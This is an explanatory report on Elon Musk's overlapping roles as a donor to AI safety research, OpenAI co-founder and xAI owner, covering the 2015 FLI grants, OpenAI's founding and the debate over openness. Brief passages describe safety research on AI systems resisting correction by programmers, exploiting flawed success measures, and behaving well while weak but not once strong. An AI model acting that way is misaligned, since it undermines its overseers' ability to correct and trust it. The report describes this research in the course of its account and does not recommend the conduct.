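# Elon Musk as AI risk donor, OpenAI co-founder and xAI owner

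## What were Musk's three roles, and which organisations are involved?

Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and is among the best-known people to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. He has acted on that warning in ways that are hard to reconcile. In January 2015 he committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he helped found OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In 2023 he started a rival company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

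Musk has been a donor to AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm), a co-founder and funder of OpenAI, and the owner of xAI, a competing laboratory. These roles carry different interests. A donor gets no share in what the money produces. A co-founder who sits on the board, as Musk did at OpenAI until 2018, has a legal duty of loyalty to the organisation. An owner gains when the company wins customers and staff, and loses when a rival wins them. Someone could sincerely want safe AI in all three roles, but how much he would gain from a rival slowing down, for example, differs greatly between them.

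### The organisations and the terms

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the US nonprofit that received the 2015 gift. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of its five founders, according to *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. Tallinn also co-founded CSER. FLI's *Our history* dates the launch event to May 2014 and records a grant programme for AI safety research in 2015 and the "pause letter" of March 2023, a call for laboratories to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* from March 2022 also lists Musk on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board.

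DeepMind is a London AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Musk owned a stake in it and tried to buy the rest, but he never controlled it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Musk co-chaired its board with Sam Altman, who was then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. OpenAI has since become a group that includes a for-profit company.

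Tesla is included because its driver-assistance and self-driving software is AI, and AI laboratories want to hire people who can build such software. xAI, Musk's own laboratory, makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, and the laboratory has been called SpaceXAI since July 2026.

These laboratories say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary. ABC News, covering the 2026 trial, described AGI as technology that "surpasses humans at many tasks". Musk's first lawsuit, the *Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2024), which the law firm Irell & Manella filed for him, describes a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. The definition mattered financially because, according to the complaint, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not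 cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been achieved. Musk's lawyers argued that GPT-4 already qualified as AGI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-driven collapse in employment would be a disaster, but it would count as existential only if humanity could never recover from it.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work and pay salaries, but it must keep any surplus for its stated purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate followed this pattern. The *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025), which the lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen filed for Musk and xAI, quotes the certificate as dedicating the organisation's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and barring any private person from benefiting from its income or assets.

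Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation has shareholders who can take profits, though its charter also names a public purpose. Musk set up xAI in this form under Nevada law. The amended complaint attributes this choice to his fear of AGI and cites the annual social impact report that the form requires. That reporting duty is a much weaker constraint than the ban on private gain that OpenAI started under.

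A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money goes. The donor can only recommend, because the money already belongs to the charity that runs the account. This can matter a good deal if the donor later sues over how someone spent the money.

### How Musk came to the subject, 2012 to 2014

Musk learned to worry about AI from Demis Hassabis, who was building it at DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives the fullest account. The two men met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory. There Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines might surpass people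 and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind, in Isaacson's words "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

Gizmodo, retelling a New York Times report of the meeting, adds that Hassabis was seeking investment from Musk when he gave the warning. The 2024 complaint describes the factory visit and the warning, but its narrative of the years 2012 to 2014 leaves out Musk's investment, so anyone who read only that narrative would not learn that he was a shareholder.

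Besides DeepMind, Musk invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that aimed to build a computer that thinks like a person. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he was not after a return on either investment and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". Weiss (2014) reported his comments the next day in *Elon Musk*, and Fortune (2017) repeated the explanation.

Musk's explanation is more credible because he gave it well before he had any lawsuit to win, and because $5 million was a small sum for him. But he gave it five months after the news of DeepMind's sale to Google, so it is an after-the-fact account rather than a record of what he intended in 2012. His next move also went far beyond monitoring.

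A few weeks after the talk with Hassabis, Musk told his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, about DeepMind. The two argued about AI repeatedly. In Isaacson's telling, the quarrel peaked at Musk's birthday party in 2013, where Musk said that AI systems without safeguards might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page answered that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that a conscious machine might be worth as much as a conscious human. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased towards his own species. The 2024 complaint tells the story in almost the same words as Isaacson's extract, which had appeared five months earlier, so it adds little independent confirmation. Musk has kept returning to the episode, and Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's existence to that insult when he testified in April 2026.

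At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves, and spent an hour on a Skype call trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. According to Isaacson, Musk pleaded that Page must not control AI's future. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and the news came out in January 2014.

The LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Musk may have helped prompt Google's purchase himself by boasting to Page about his investment. It also reports that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power to train and run AI systems. Musk's ability to raise that kind of money looked doubtful at the time. If that is right, his bid failed more over resources than over which buyer would be more careful with the technology.

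Musk's best-known public warnings came after this defeat. In the CNBC interview he brought up the *Terminator* films. Over the summer he read *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which asks what happens when machines surpass people in general intelligence and whether people could still control them. On 2 August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* notes that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that such machines could threaten human existence.

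The comparison with nuclear weapons reached far more people than Bostrom's book could have, but it compares only the stakes and doesn't explain how the harm would come about. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, summarises Musk's own short reasoning as the idea that machines smarter than people could turn against them.

Metz also reports two events from late 2014 that show how closely Musk's warnings and his business interests were already linked. On 19 November Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had Musk to dinner with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers, who tried to convince him that his warnings were wrong. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, recalled that Musk held to his view, saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on self-driving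 cars at Tesla.

Someone can consistently think that superhuman AI is dangerous and that driving software is useful. But Musk was an AI investor for more than two years before he was a safety donor. He bought into an AI company in 2012, tried to buy it outright around the start of 2014, and was recruiting AI staff for Tesla by the end of that year. He donated to FLI in January 2015.

Tallinn followed much the same path, according to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020). He first became alarmed through an early investment in DeepMind, then went on to fund several organisations working on existential risk and to back OpenAI early on. In those years, people who had seen the inside of an AI company often took the danger seriously, and investing was one way to get inside. Unlike Tallinn, at least as Kahn portrays him, Musk also wanted to run a laboratory.

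### Which roles overlapped, and when

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said then that he would continue to donate and advise (Fortune, 2018). According to the 2024 complaint, he last contributed on 14 September 2020. His legal fight with OpenAI now involves more than one case. In *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, Katz (2026) reported in September that a separate antitrust case against OpenAI was continuing.

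| Period | AI safety donor | Position towards OpenAI | Own AI interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to January 2014 | No known safety gift | OpenAI does not exist yet | Stake in DeepMind; failed attempt to buy it |
| February to December 2014 | Public warnings, no known gift | OpenAI does not exist yet | Stake in Vicarious; Tesla seeks AI researchers |
| January to November 2015 | Commits $10 million to FLI | Plans the laboratory with Altman | Tesla |
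| December 2015 to February 2018 | FLI's grants from the gift under way | Co-chair and largest early funder | Tesla |
| February 2018 to September 2020 | Past donor | Off the board, still giving money | Tesla |
| September 2020 to February 2023 | Past donor; on FLI's advisory board in March 2022 | No formal role | Tesla |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Past donor; signs FLI's pause letter | Public critic | Tesla; founds xAI |
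| February 2024 to May 2026 | Past donor | Plaintiff, until the jury's verdict of 18 May 2026 | Tesla; xAI, which SpaceX acquires in early 2026 |
| May to December 2026 | Past donor | Opponent in the antitrust case | Tesla; SpaceX, with xAI inside it (SpaceXAI from July) |

As the last column shows, since 2012 Musk has had a commercial interest in AI whenever he has spoken or given money on the subject. That interest has grown from a $5 million stake to a laboratory of his own.

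A conflict of interest exists when someone has a duty to judge on behalf of others and a personal interest that could sway that judgement. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company comes to court, even if the ruling is correct. A conflict alone does not show misconduct. That requires something more, such as evidence that the interest changed a decision or that the person hid the conflict from people entitled to know about it. The usual remedies are to disclose the interest, stay out of the decision or give up one of the two positions. OpenAI presented Musk's exit in 2018 as the last of these, saying that Tesla's growing focus on AI would otherwise create "a potential future conflict".

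A conflict of interest in the strict legal sense involves a duty, and Musk's duties differed between his roles. As a director of OpenAI, he had such a conflict because he owed it loyalty while running a company that might want the same engineers. He owed no comparable duty to FLI as a donor or to OpenAI as the owner of xAI, and he was free to sign a letter asking other laboratories to pause. In those two roles, his interests did not breach a duty, but they are a reason to check his arguments against other evidence. For example, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the court that people trying to make money from AI must not control it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. The admission is awkward for him, but it does not make his claim false.

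The same caution applies to Musk's critics. In late 2024, when Musk was expected to help shape the incoming Trump administration's technology policy, the investor Reid Hoffman wrote that owning xAI gave Musk a "serious conflict of interest" in setting federal AI rules, as Fortune (2024) reported. Hoffman had a point, since rules for AI companies would bind xAI's rivals as well as xAI. But Hoffman is a defendant in Musk's amended complaint against OpenAI.

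## What did the 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute pay for?

Musk gave the $10 million after taking part in a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico over the weekend of 2 January 2015. The conference brought together AI researchers, lawyers, economists and the few people then working on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, sent much of its staff. Tallinn paid for the meeting, according to CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers.

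Shortly afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a paper on research priorities that came out of the conference. AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind. On 15 January Musk gave those signatures as his reason for donating: "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M." *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) relayed the announcement the same day.

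Musk hardly needed persuading, since he had spent the previous summer warning the public. But the letter gave him something to fund, because there was now a published list of research questions that mainstream scientists had signed. Some of them worked at Facebook, whose researchers had tried to talk him out of his fears over dinner two months earlier. The letter was much milder than Musk's own warnings, so people could sign it without believing that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

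### The terms of the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for short initial proposals by 1 March, about six weeks after Musk's announcement. Finalists had until 17 May to write a full proposal, and FLI promised decisions by about 1 July. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, and centre grants of up to $2 million for new institutes working on AI policy.

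To qualify, research had to aim at making AI safer or more beneficial, not simply more capable. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, compared the difference to that between two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one trying to make the reactor more efficient and the other making sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

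Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists then ranked the finalists. Under the published procedure, Musk had no role in choosing the winners. FLI sent its recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), only $6 million of Musk's $10 million was available for the first round, and FLI had to spend $2 million of it a year for three years. This fixed schedule was a problem because funding short projects could leave money unspent. If all projects started together and cost the same each year, and $500,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, FLI would spend $2 million in the first year and $1.5 million in each of the next two. It would have no way to use the remaining $1 million.

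Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, had followed the competition from the start. It saw a rare chance to draw mainstream academics into AI safety, and worried that a badly run competition would put them off. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. They concluded that with $6 million, the panel would have to reject promising work. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. Its money could also pay for shorter projects, and Lempel helped rework about ten budgets to fit the three-year rule.

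Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with both OpenAI and xAI. He had a small influence on where Musk's money went in 2015, when he joined the review panel. In a follow-up about a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy recounted that he had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

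Meanwhile, FLI held $4 million of Musk's pledge in reserve. It planned to spend the money later on whichever areas turned out best, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The plan was reasonable because nobody knew what would work in the field, but it meant that a second donor had to fund good proposals that would otherwise have missed out while part of Musk's pledge was unspent. Open Philanthropy had considered whether the $6 million limit might rise and judged it unlikely.

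### Who won, and how much

On 1 July FLI named 37 winners from almost 300 applicants. In *And the winners are…* (2015), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president, put the grants' total at about $7 million over three years.

The 37 awards totaled $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. One award of $1.5 million took more than a fifth of the money, and the other 36 averaged about $153,000. If FLI used all $6 million of Musk's share, he paid for roughly 83% of the round and Open Philanthropy paid for 17%. FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower total of $6.5 million, which would put Musk's part at about $5.3 million. Vanian attributed the whole $7 million to Musk, overlooking the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

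The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the $1.5 million as an award to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy, with Bostrom as lead investigator. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant shared by the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. So the largest award from Musk's gift went to the author whose book Musk had recommended the summer before, and to a Cambridge centre that Musk advised. These connections look like favouritism, but very few groups were working on the subject, and any serious competition would probably have funded some of them.

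People involved in the competition had other ties to one another. Two grant winners, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute and a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. GiveWell disclosed this and several other connections, including that the director of one applicant organisation shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy's representatives, who knew some of the applicants, attended the panel's final meeting and thought it had judged proposals on quality, without favouring either established academics or the existing AI safety groups.

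### What the grantees produced

Russell, later a witness in the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, used his grant to study how a machine could learn what people want. In an existing method called inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers the goals that would explain the actions. Russell's group turned this into a game for a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore does best by learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with Dylan Hadfield-Menell as first author, presented the idea at one of the main machine learning conferences.

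Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a weakness in the same method. The usual algorithms assume that people act in their own best interests. If someone puts off a tax return every evening for a month, such an algorithm may infer that they don't want it done. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans and his colleagues tried to infer preferences while allowing for ignorance, poor planning and procrastination. Evans also produced an interactive online textbook, AgentModels.org.

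Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, looked for a way to keep people in control of AI systems without asking them to approve every decision. Constant approval is safe but slow, while a system left alone with the wrong goal could do serious damage. He proposed that the system do what a human operator would have done if consulted. For this to be safe, the system must predict the operator correctly, and the operator must be able to oversee work too complicated to follow unaided. FLI's list of publications includes no paper with Christiano as first author, but the list is only a selection, so this doesn't show that he produced nothing.

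The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied more abstract problems. One was corrigibility, meaning that an AI system doesn't resist correction by its programmers. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist, because a corrected version might stop pursuing that goal. In papers on related questions written during the grant, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them, and Jessica Taylor described a "quantilizer", a system that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the top one. If the system's measure of success is flawed, the top-scoring option may well be the one that exploits the flaw.

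At the new policy centre, Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), about whether AI developers should share their work freely. Musk had co-founded OpenAI only months earlier. The centre also ran two workshops on controlling AI and governing its development. In one, participants looked for flaws in the centre's research plans.

The rest of the money funded a variety of projects. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a system might recognise situations its designers hadn't foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Other recipients studied autonomous weapons, trading algorithms that might destabilise markets, and legal liability for robots. Some grants were small, such as the $49,310 given to AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller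 grant from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

By early 2017, FLI credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The paper count is generous, because FLI's published selection, which also has 43 entries, includes a working paper, technical reports and one report dated 2013, two years before the grants began. These figures show that the grantees were active in the field, but give little indication of whether their research made AI safer.

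### Small budgets and little deep learning

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall but had complaints about how FLI ran it. Some of these are relevant to what the money could buy.

The schedule was tight, and FLI was then an all-volunteer organisation. Some applicants couldn't tell which topics qualified, and others didn't know how to handle the rule limiting university overheads to 15% of a grant. FLI was also raising money from Open Philanthropy while acting as its partner, which gave it a reason to make the proposals sound good. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications, they found notably fewer very strong ones than they had expected from FLI's estimate.

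FLI also emailed finalists asking them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget." It told them that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project an even better chance. FLI argued that because it paid so little overhead, a dollar from FLI would buy more research than a dollar from a federal agency. Small grants also let it back more people and ideas, which makes sense when nobody knows which idea will matter.

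But a well-funded laboratory may not find a long application for a small grant worth the trouble. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly to blame, and that this helped explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the training of large neural networks. It never got to ask the applicants who withdrew, so this remains a guess. The awards did include some deep learning, such as a study of how to tell when an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong. Still, the gap looks larger now than in 2015, because today's leading AI systems are built on deep learning.

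Many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might describe work they were going to do anyway as AI safety. Small grants probably make that more tempting, because a sum that can't pay for one full-time person is unlikely to change a laboratory's direction but can easily add to the funding of a project already under way.

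### The second round and the money left over

FLI held its next competition in 2018, with a narrower focus on AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and FLI awarded $2 million. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed ten winners and confirmed that the money came from Musk's original pledge.

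| | First round, 2015 | Second round, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Nearly 300 | 181 |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Total awarded | About $7 million | $2 million |
| Average award | About $190,000 | $200,000 |
| From Musk | Up to $6 million | $2 million |
| From Open Philanthropy | $1,186,000 | Nothing |

Evans won another grant, of $225,000. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on AI governance, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements. Musk had left OpenAI's board five months before FLI announced these awards.

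The two rounds account for at most $8 million of Musk's $10 million, or about $7.3 million if FLI's lower total for the first round is right. Neither announcement explains what happened to the rest. FLI may have spent it on running the programme or on other work, or Musk may not have paid the full $10 million.

### How large was the gift for its time?

Before the gift, AI safety was a very small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post, estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By that estimate, Musk's pledge was nearly six times what the field spent in 2014.

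That comparison makes the gift look slightly too large, since FLI spread the money over several years. The estimate assumes that grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their awards in 2016. On a $7 million round, that is about $2.6 million, close to two-fifths of all AI safety spending in 2016. It would also explain most of the rise from 2015. MIRI's growth and the first industry researchers account for most of the increase in 2015, when FLI's grantees had barely started.

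These figures are rough. They cover only organisations that said they worked on AI safety or that people in the field identified as doing so. They leave out ordinary computer science on checking and controlling software, some of which may have been just as useful. The figures for companies are based on informal conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. But even if the figures are far off, Musk's money was one of the field's biggest sources of funds for about a year.

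### What lasted

The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's follow-up. Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy thought another nine were unlikely to have happened without the competition, and might have been willing to fund them itself. It probably wouldn't have funded the six policy and strategy projects. Eight more grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought they might well have done similar work anyway.

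By that count, about a third of the projects stood out. But Open Philanthropy hadn't studied them in depth and had low confidence in these judgements. It also wasn't a detached judge, since it had paid for part of the round, FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and Dewey had moved from running the competition to working for Open Philanthropy. Still, the assessment deserves some trust because it is often unflattering. Lempel, for example, doubted that the grant had been worth all the time he spent on it.

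The gift's wider effects are harder to establish. The National Science Foundation, a US government funder, used language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals after Russell argued for it. One of its programme directors had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so the letter may have contributed more than Musk's money. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether publicity about the grants had encouraged a US military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence that it had.

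The link between the grants and later work is clearer at Berkeley. While he held his grant, Russell taught a graduate course there called "Human-Compatible AI" with Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan. Open Philanthropy, the smaller donor in 2015, then helped him establish the Center for Human-Compatible AI. His collaborators included Griffiths, Dragan and Michael Wellman, who had won an FLI grant to study trading algorithms. Musk's gift had supported several of these researchers early on.

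## Why did a funder of AI safety research help found an AI laboratory?

Musk began planning a laboratory while FLI was still choosing its grant winners. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed him that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would receive start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

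Altman's comparison suited his argument, since many scientists joined the original Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

### From the first email to the announcement

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled many dinners about AI that year, especially over the summer, and said Musk attended many of them. According to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), they discussed whether it would be safer to have a few AI systems under big corporations or many independent ones, and settled on many because the systems could keep one another in check.

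By 24 June Altman had a plan for the laboratory. It became an exhibit in the 2026 trial and appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also expected ongoing discussion about which work to publish and which to withhold. Musk replied "Agree on all", a week before FLI announced its grants.

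Having five people decide what is good for the world is a rather concentrated form of control, which the project was meant to prevent. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a version of this problem just after the launch. He told a reporter that OpenAI said it wanted a good outcome for all, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reproduced his comments, including a warning that things can go wrong even without a profit motive.

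The plans for a board changed over the autumn. In October Altman proposed that he and Musk start a "Safety Board" to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On 20 November Altman suggested a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher at Google, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This partly addressed Lin's worry, though the three insiders would have picked the outsiders.

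Musk's reply that day didn't mention the safety rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he doubted that it should be a nonprofit. He thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator shares would muddle their incentives, and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange during the lawsuit as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start.

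Musk had doubts, but they seem to have been brief. In another email that November, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under US tax law, whose surplus would go into its own reserves. The Verge gives no day for this email, but it probably came a few days after the doubts, because Musk mentions a great call with Greg Brockman, the former technology chief of the payments company Stripe, and Brockman wrote to Musk after a call on 22 November. Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wrote that he was ready to take time away from Tesla and SpaceX because "action should follow belief" if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat.

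On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening. In both, they promised to spread AI as broadly as possible but didn't mention safety. The founders added it before publication. In the published text, which Conn (2015) reposted for FLI on 11 December in *OpenAI Announced*, they wrote that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." They also promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, but not that everything would be published. They didn't mention the planned rule on board consent.

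### The founders' argument

The founders never set out their whole case in one place, but their emails and interviews from 2015 and 2016 contain the parts:

1. Somebody will build AGI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Google, with DeepMind, is far ahead, so without a serious rival it will probably get there first.
3. The main danger is that one company or person will control AGI, with nothing strong enough to check them.
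4. If many people have AI of similar strength, the well-meaning majority can contain the rest.
5. A nonprofit laboratory that cares about safety can hire well enough to compete with Google, and will share what it builds because it has no shareholders to enrich.
6. Starting such a laboratory therefore lowers the risk.

The 2015 gift reflected a different idea of the danger. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, written at the policy centre FLI had funded, separates two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who command such systems to use them for the common good. Most of FLI's technical grants went to the control problem. If Russell worked out how a machine could learn what people want, the answer would be useful whoever built AGI, including Google.

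OpenAI's founders based their case mainly on the political problem. FLI had declined to fund research that simply made AI more capable, but OpenAI had to make AI more capable, because a laboratory far behind Google could not be a counterweight to it.

At the 2026 trial, Musk recounted a quarrel with Larry Page over whether it would matter if AI replaced humanity. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes the conclusion he drew from it: "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." He was telling the story in a lawsuit he was trying to win, but if he really thought Page didn't mind AI replacing humanity, he had reason to fear not only that Google had too much power, but also that it might be careless about losing control of what it built.

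These two fears call for different remedies. Spreading the technology widely makes sense if the danger is unchecked power, but makes things worse if the danger is carelessness, because some recipients will be careless. In that case, a careful laboratory should try to get ahead and keep its methods to itself. The founders wanted to be both open and ahead, and their critics soon noticed the conflict.

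### Should a safety-minded laboratory publish its work?

In a December 2015 interview, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether giving AI away would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and can collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AI systems would contain bad actors in the same way. He said a single system far more powerful than anything else would be worse because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

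Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that this answer assumed a superhuman AI could be controlled. If Dr. Evil could reliably steer such a machine, Alexander wrote, humanity would already have solved the harder problem of control. He then imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if he has better people and better ideas. If he publishes those ideas, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on his machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

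Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. That would leave little time for many rival systems to develop and balance each other. It would also leave little time for testing, and a system that behaved well while weak might not do so once strong.

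He then asked when concentrated control would be bad enough to justify the risk. If AI improves slowly, he argued, governments can break up a monopoly before it becomes too powerful. If it improves so fast that its owner could overpower a government, that is the hard takeoff again, where untested AI is the larger danger. The argument about slow improvement is weaker, because it relies on governments to act against a company they may have come to depend on. His example, Microsoft, survived the threats to break it up. So far AI has also improved over years, with several laboratories close together, which is nearer to the world the founders pictured, but we can't tell from this how fast the last steps will be.

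FLI, the charity that had received Musk's gift, soon reposted Alexander's essay, which made a detailed case against Musk's next project. In *Clopen AI*, also for FLI, Krakovna (2016) described a split over the project among people who worked on AI safety, and thought the fear of concentrated power was justified.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who had first warned Musk about AI, emailed him a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might be very dangerous. Earlier releases of the email blacked out Hassabis's name, but it appears in the trial version, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces.

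Hassabis ran the laboratory that OpenAI had set out to rival, so he had his own reasons to want OpenAI to change course. But the objection was Alexander's, and it needed an answer whatever Hassabis's motives were. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues within six minutes. Sutskever, by now OpenAI's research director, replied in less than an hour. He summarised the objection fairly and largely accepted it. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

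This reply answers part of Alexander's objection. A laboratory that stops publishing in time gives Dr. Amoral only its early, less dangerous ideas. But the laboratory has to recognise when to stop, and a hard takeoff may give very little warning.

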